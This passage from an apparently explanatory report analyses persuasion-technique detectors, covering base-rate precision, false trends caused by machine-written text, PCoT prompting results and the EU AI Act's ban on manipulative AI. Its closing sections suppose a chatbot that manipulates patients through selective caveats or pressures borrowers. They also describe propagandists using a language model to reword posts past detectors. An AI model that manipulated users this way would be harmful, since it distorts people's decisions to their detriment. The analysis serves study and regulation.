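Another tool, from the EU-funded project vera.ai, is closer to word-level detection. The University of Sheffield's *Multilingual News Article Persuasion Technique Classifier* marks which sentences in an article use each technique. It accepts 104 languages but works best in the six it was trained on.

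### When the target is rare

The precision of a detector depends on how common its target is. If p is the share of texts that are propaganda, and the false alarm rate is the share of the other texts that the detector flags, then

precision = p × recall / (p × recall + (1 − p) × false alarm rate)

The table illustrates what would happen if a detector that catches 77% of propaganda and wrongly flags 14.4% of everything else checked 100,000 texts. Jose and colleagues' whole-article detector had these rates on articles by Llama 3.1, if an article counts as propaganda only when its prompt asked for propaganda.

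| Share that is propaganda | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Missed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1,540 | 14,112 | 460 | 10% |
| 28% | 21,560 | 10,368 | 6,440 | 68% |
| 68% | 52,360 | 4,608 | 15,640 | 92% |

The detector is the same in every row, but about one flag in ten is correct when 2% of the texts are propaganda, compared with about two in three when 28% are. The 28% figure is the share of propaganda among ProBel's English texts, and the 68% figure is the share of manipulative posts in the Telegram competition.

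General news may be closer to the first row. For *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Reitis-Munstermann, Kotseva and colleagues collected 293,729 articles about generative AI from mainstream media and 4,813 from unverified sources, or 1.6% of the total. This share is only a rough guide, because unverified sources also publish ordinary news and mainstream media can publish propaganda.

In the first row, catching more propaganda would hardly raise precision. A detector that missed nothing would still have a precision of only 12% at the same false alarm rate. For half of the flags to be right, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 14.4% to 1.6%, and for nine in ten to be right, it would have to fall below 0.2%.

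Detectors that mark words or sentences get many chances to make a mistake in each article. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 2% of harmless sentences. If its mistakes are independent, it will flag at least one sentence in 45% of harmless 30-sentence articles. Real mistakes tend to cluster in certain articles, so the true figure would probably be lower. Still, long articles will get more wrong flags than short ones, so a monitor that counts every article with at least one flag will partly be measuring length.

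### How much error each use can tolerate

Ranking texts for human review tolerates the most error. If 2% of texts are propaganda, a reviewer will find about 20 pieces of it in 1,000 random texts and about 98 in 1,000 flagged ones. A false alarm wastes only the time the reviewer takes to dismiss it, and highlighted words can shorten that time.

If the JRC ran the illustrative detector on all 500,000 pages its monitor processes in a day, and 2% were propaganda, it would flag about 78,000 of them. At one minute each, checking these would take 163 people a full working day. A team would have to read only the highest-scoring texts and accept missing more propaganda. It would also struggle to find out what it misses, because a sample of 1,000 unflagged texts would contain only five or six pieces of propaganda.

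Tracking a technique over time tolerates many individual mistakes, as long as the error rates stay the same or someone keeps measuring them.

Labels for readers need much higher precision because a reader sees one label on one article and can't average out the errors. In the 2% case, nine in ten labelled texts would be harmless. The wording of the label also matters, because calling an article "propaganda" accuses its author of something the detector hasn't measured, while "contains emotive language" can be correct even for an honest article.

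A detector used to remove texts automatically must make almost no errors. The illustrative detector would delete 14,112 harmless texts to remove 1,540 pieces of propaganda. Even if its false positive rate were low enough for nine in ten flags to be correct, it would wrongly delete about 170 of every 100,000 texts, or more than 800 a day at the scale of the JRC's monitor. The general-purpose models tested on Persuaficial's English news have far higher false positive rates than that.

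### How a change of writer can create a false trend

A chart of flagged articles shows correct flags and false alarms added together:

flagged share = p × recall + (1 − p) × false alarm rate

Suppose 10% of an outlet's articles are propaganda. When people write the articles, a detector catches 77% of the propaganda and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, so it flags 7.7% + 4.5% = 12.2% of all articles. The outlet then has a language model write everything, and the false alarm rate rises to 14.4% because the model often uses phrases such as "our community". The detector still catches 77% of the propaganda, so it now flags 7.7% + 13.0% = 20.7% of all articles. The share of flagged articles has risen by about 70%, although the share that is propaganda hasn't changed.

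Switching from one model to another could have the same effect. Jose and colleagues' detector flagged many of the supposedly neutral articles written by Mistral and none of those written by GPT-4o, though some of Mistral's may have been slanted.

Detection errors can also lead a monitor to see a decline in persuasion where there is none. On Persuaficial's English news, GPT-4.1 Mini detected 72% of human-written persuasion but only 31% of the subtle rewrites, and it flagged 23% of the non-persuasive passages. If 10% of a site's articles were persuasive and their writers all switched to subtle rewriting, the flagged share would fall from 27.9% to 23.8%.

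Someone who knows the error rates can correct for them:

p = (flagged share − false alarm rate) / (recall − false alarm rate)

In the outlet's case, (20.7 − 14.4) / (77 − 14.4) gives the correct 10%. To get these rates, a team would have to regularly label a new random sample of human-written texts by hand, and another of machine-written texts. General-purpose models now recognise most fully machine-written documents, so the team could sort the texts first, though articles that a person and a model wrote together are harder to sort.

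Error rates from one set of texts may not apply to another. Texty's model made far fewer false alarms on posts from Ukraine's public broadcaster than on its test posts, so using the test error rates to correct the channel's estimated share of manipulative posts would give a number below zero.

Comparisons between groups of outlets have the same weakness. If the JRC's detector makes errors equally often on both kinds of source, the real gap is wider than the reported gap between 65% and 40%, because such errors bring the two figures closer together. If it makes more false alarms on the unverified sources, the real gap could be narrower.

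### Whether technique cues help find disinformation

The best evidence that these cues can help comes from PCoT, a method that Modzelewski and colleagues tested on five language models. A model first reads definitions of six persuasion strategies, decides which ones a text uses and explains its answers. In a second prompt, it receives the text and this analysis and decides whether the text is disinformation. The team used samples of 400 to 500 texts from each of five datasets and did not train the models on the task.

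| Method | Average F1 for disinformation |
|---|---|
| Ordinary prompts | 0.711 |
| Persuasion analysis and decision in one prompt | 0.765 |
| Two prompts, with only a general definition of persuasion | 0.791 (calculated) |
| Two prompts, with definitions of the six strategies | 0.815 |

About three quarters of the improvement remained without the list of strategies, so most of the benefit came from making the models reason about persuasion before answering. The list added only about 0.02 to F1. The full method raised F1 more on news articles (from 0.715 to 0.842) than on social media posts (from 0.700 to 0.758).

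PCoT helped little when a model found no persuasion in a text. F1 for those texts rose only from 0.368 to 0.392, and for Claude 3 Haiku it fell from 0.295 to 0.177. Modzelewski and colleagues suggest that fact-checking matters more in such cases. All the models date from 2024, so stronger ones might gain less from the extra step, or might already do something similar unprompted.

The scores also come from collections with a lot of disinformation. It makes up about a third of the two datasets that the team built from articles published since 2024, and PCoT averaged 0.838 on those two. If precision and recall were both 0.84 on these datasets, the false alarm rate would be about 8%. In a stream where 2% of articles are disinformation, fewer than one in five of the articles flagged by the same method would be disinformation.

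That would still be far better than treating persuasion as the warning sign. The models found persuasion in most of the credible texts too, so only 2.5% of the texts flagged for a persuasion strategy in such a stream would be disinformation, and a monitor would learn almost nothing from the flag.

Some strategies are better signs of disinformation than others. Attacks on reputation, simplification, distraction and manipulative wording were clearly more common in disinformation. Justification (which includes appeals to authority) and calls to act or think in a certain way were about equally common in both kinds of text.

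### Honest texts with the same wording

One objection to these tools is that honest people also write persuasively. The JRC's glossary, Knowledge4Policy's *Persuasion techniques*, illustrates the "appeal to time" with Martin Luther King's 1963 speech: "Now is the time to make real the promises of democracy." A detector that flags this passage is working correctly, but a platform would be wrong to remove the speech or mark it as disinformation.

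Public health messages raise the same problem. "Don't wait. Flu kills thousands of people every winter, and doctors recommend the vaccine" combines urgency, fear and an appeal to authority, and it can be accurate. The Joint Research Centre notes that the techniques used to spread misinformation might also improve the communication of accurate information.

Nohlen and Bruns (2025) showed 5,121 people in five EU countries true and false claims about climate change. The seven persuasive techniques they tested reduced agreement overall, mainly by making people agree less with true claims. Some techniques, including appeals to authority, increased agreement with false claims. Persuasive wording can therefore be a poor choice for honest writers, including health communicators, but using it doesn't make a text dishonest.

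Satire is difficult because satirists exaggerate and misrepresent people on purpose, and expect readers to notice. The JRC's models also classify articles as reporting, opinion or satire, so a monitor could set satire aside before looking for techniques. Any satire missed in this first step would probably be flagged many times.

Texty also notes that it would be strange for a Ukrainian brigade to describe its battles without emotion. The same is true of people who report real abuses, since words such as "massacre" and "torture" may be both the most emotive and the most accurate ones available.

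A technique detector is only meant to find persuasion, and King's speech is persuasive, so flagging it is reasonable in a teaching tool or a study of rhetoric. But if a platform penalizes flagged text, it penalizes honest and dishonest persuasion alike. The penalty could even fall harder on honest persuasion, because a propagandist who knows about the detector can have a language model rewrite a post in calmer words, while a campaigner who doesn't know about it will keep writing emotively.

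### What the EU's ban on manipulative AI requires

The EU's AI Act bans some manipulative AI systems, but using a persuasion technique is not enough to break the ban. Article 5(1)(a) applies to anyone who puts an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it, if all of these conditions hold:

1. The system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
2. The aim or the effect is to materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
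3. This causes them to take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
4. The result causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* stresses that the ban applies only when all of its conditions are met. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *Prohibited AI practices* explains that the ban has applied since 2 February 2025 and that the Commission's guidelines on it are not binding. In June 2026, the European Parliament approved changes to the AI Act that added a ban on "nudifier" apps and kept the Act's main provisions (announced in the European Parliament's *AI Act*, 2026).

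Suppose a detector flags "last chance" in a chatbot's offer of a loan. The flag is at most weak evidence of the first condition, because the offer may really end that day. An investigator can't tell from the flag whether the customer could still make an informed decision, whether the phrase changed that decision, or whether the loan did significant harm. The investigator would need other evidence, such as the chatbot's instructions, records of its conversations, a comparison with customers who got a neutral offer, and data on what happened to the borrowers.

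A system can also change behaviour a great deal without meeting all the conditions. In the bookshop experiment, active persuasion raised the share of people choosing a sponsored book from 27% to 61%, but buying a book they don't enjoy is unlikely to count as significant harm. A chatbot could steer patients away from a treatment they need by describing it briefly and adding caveats that it leaves out for the alternative. That chatbot might meet every condition without using any word that a technique detector would flag.
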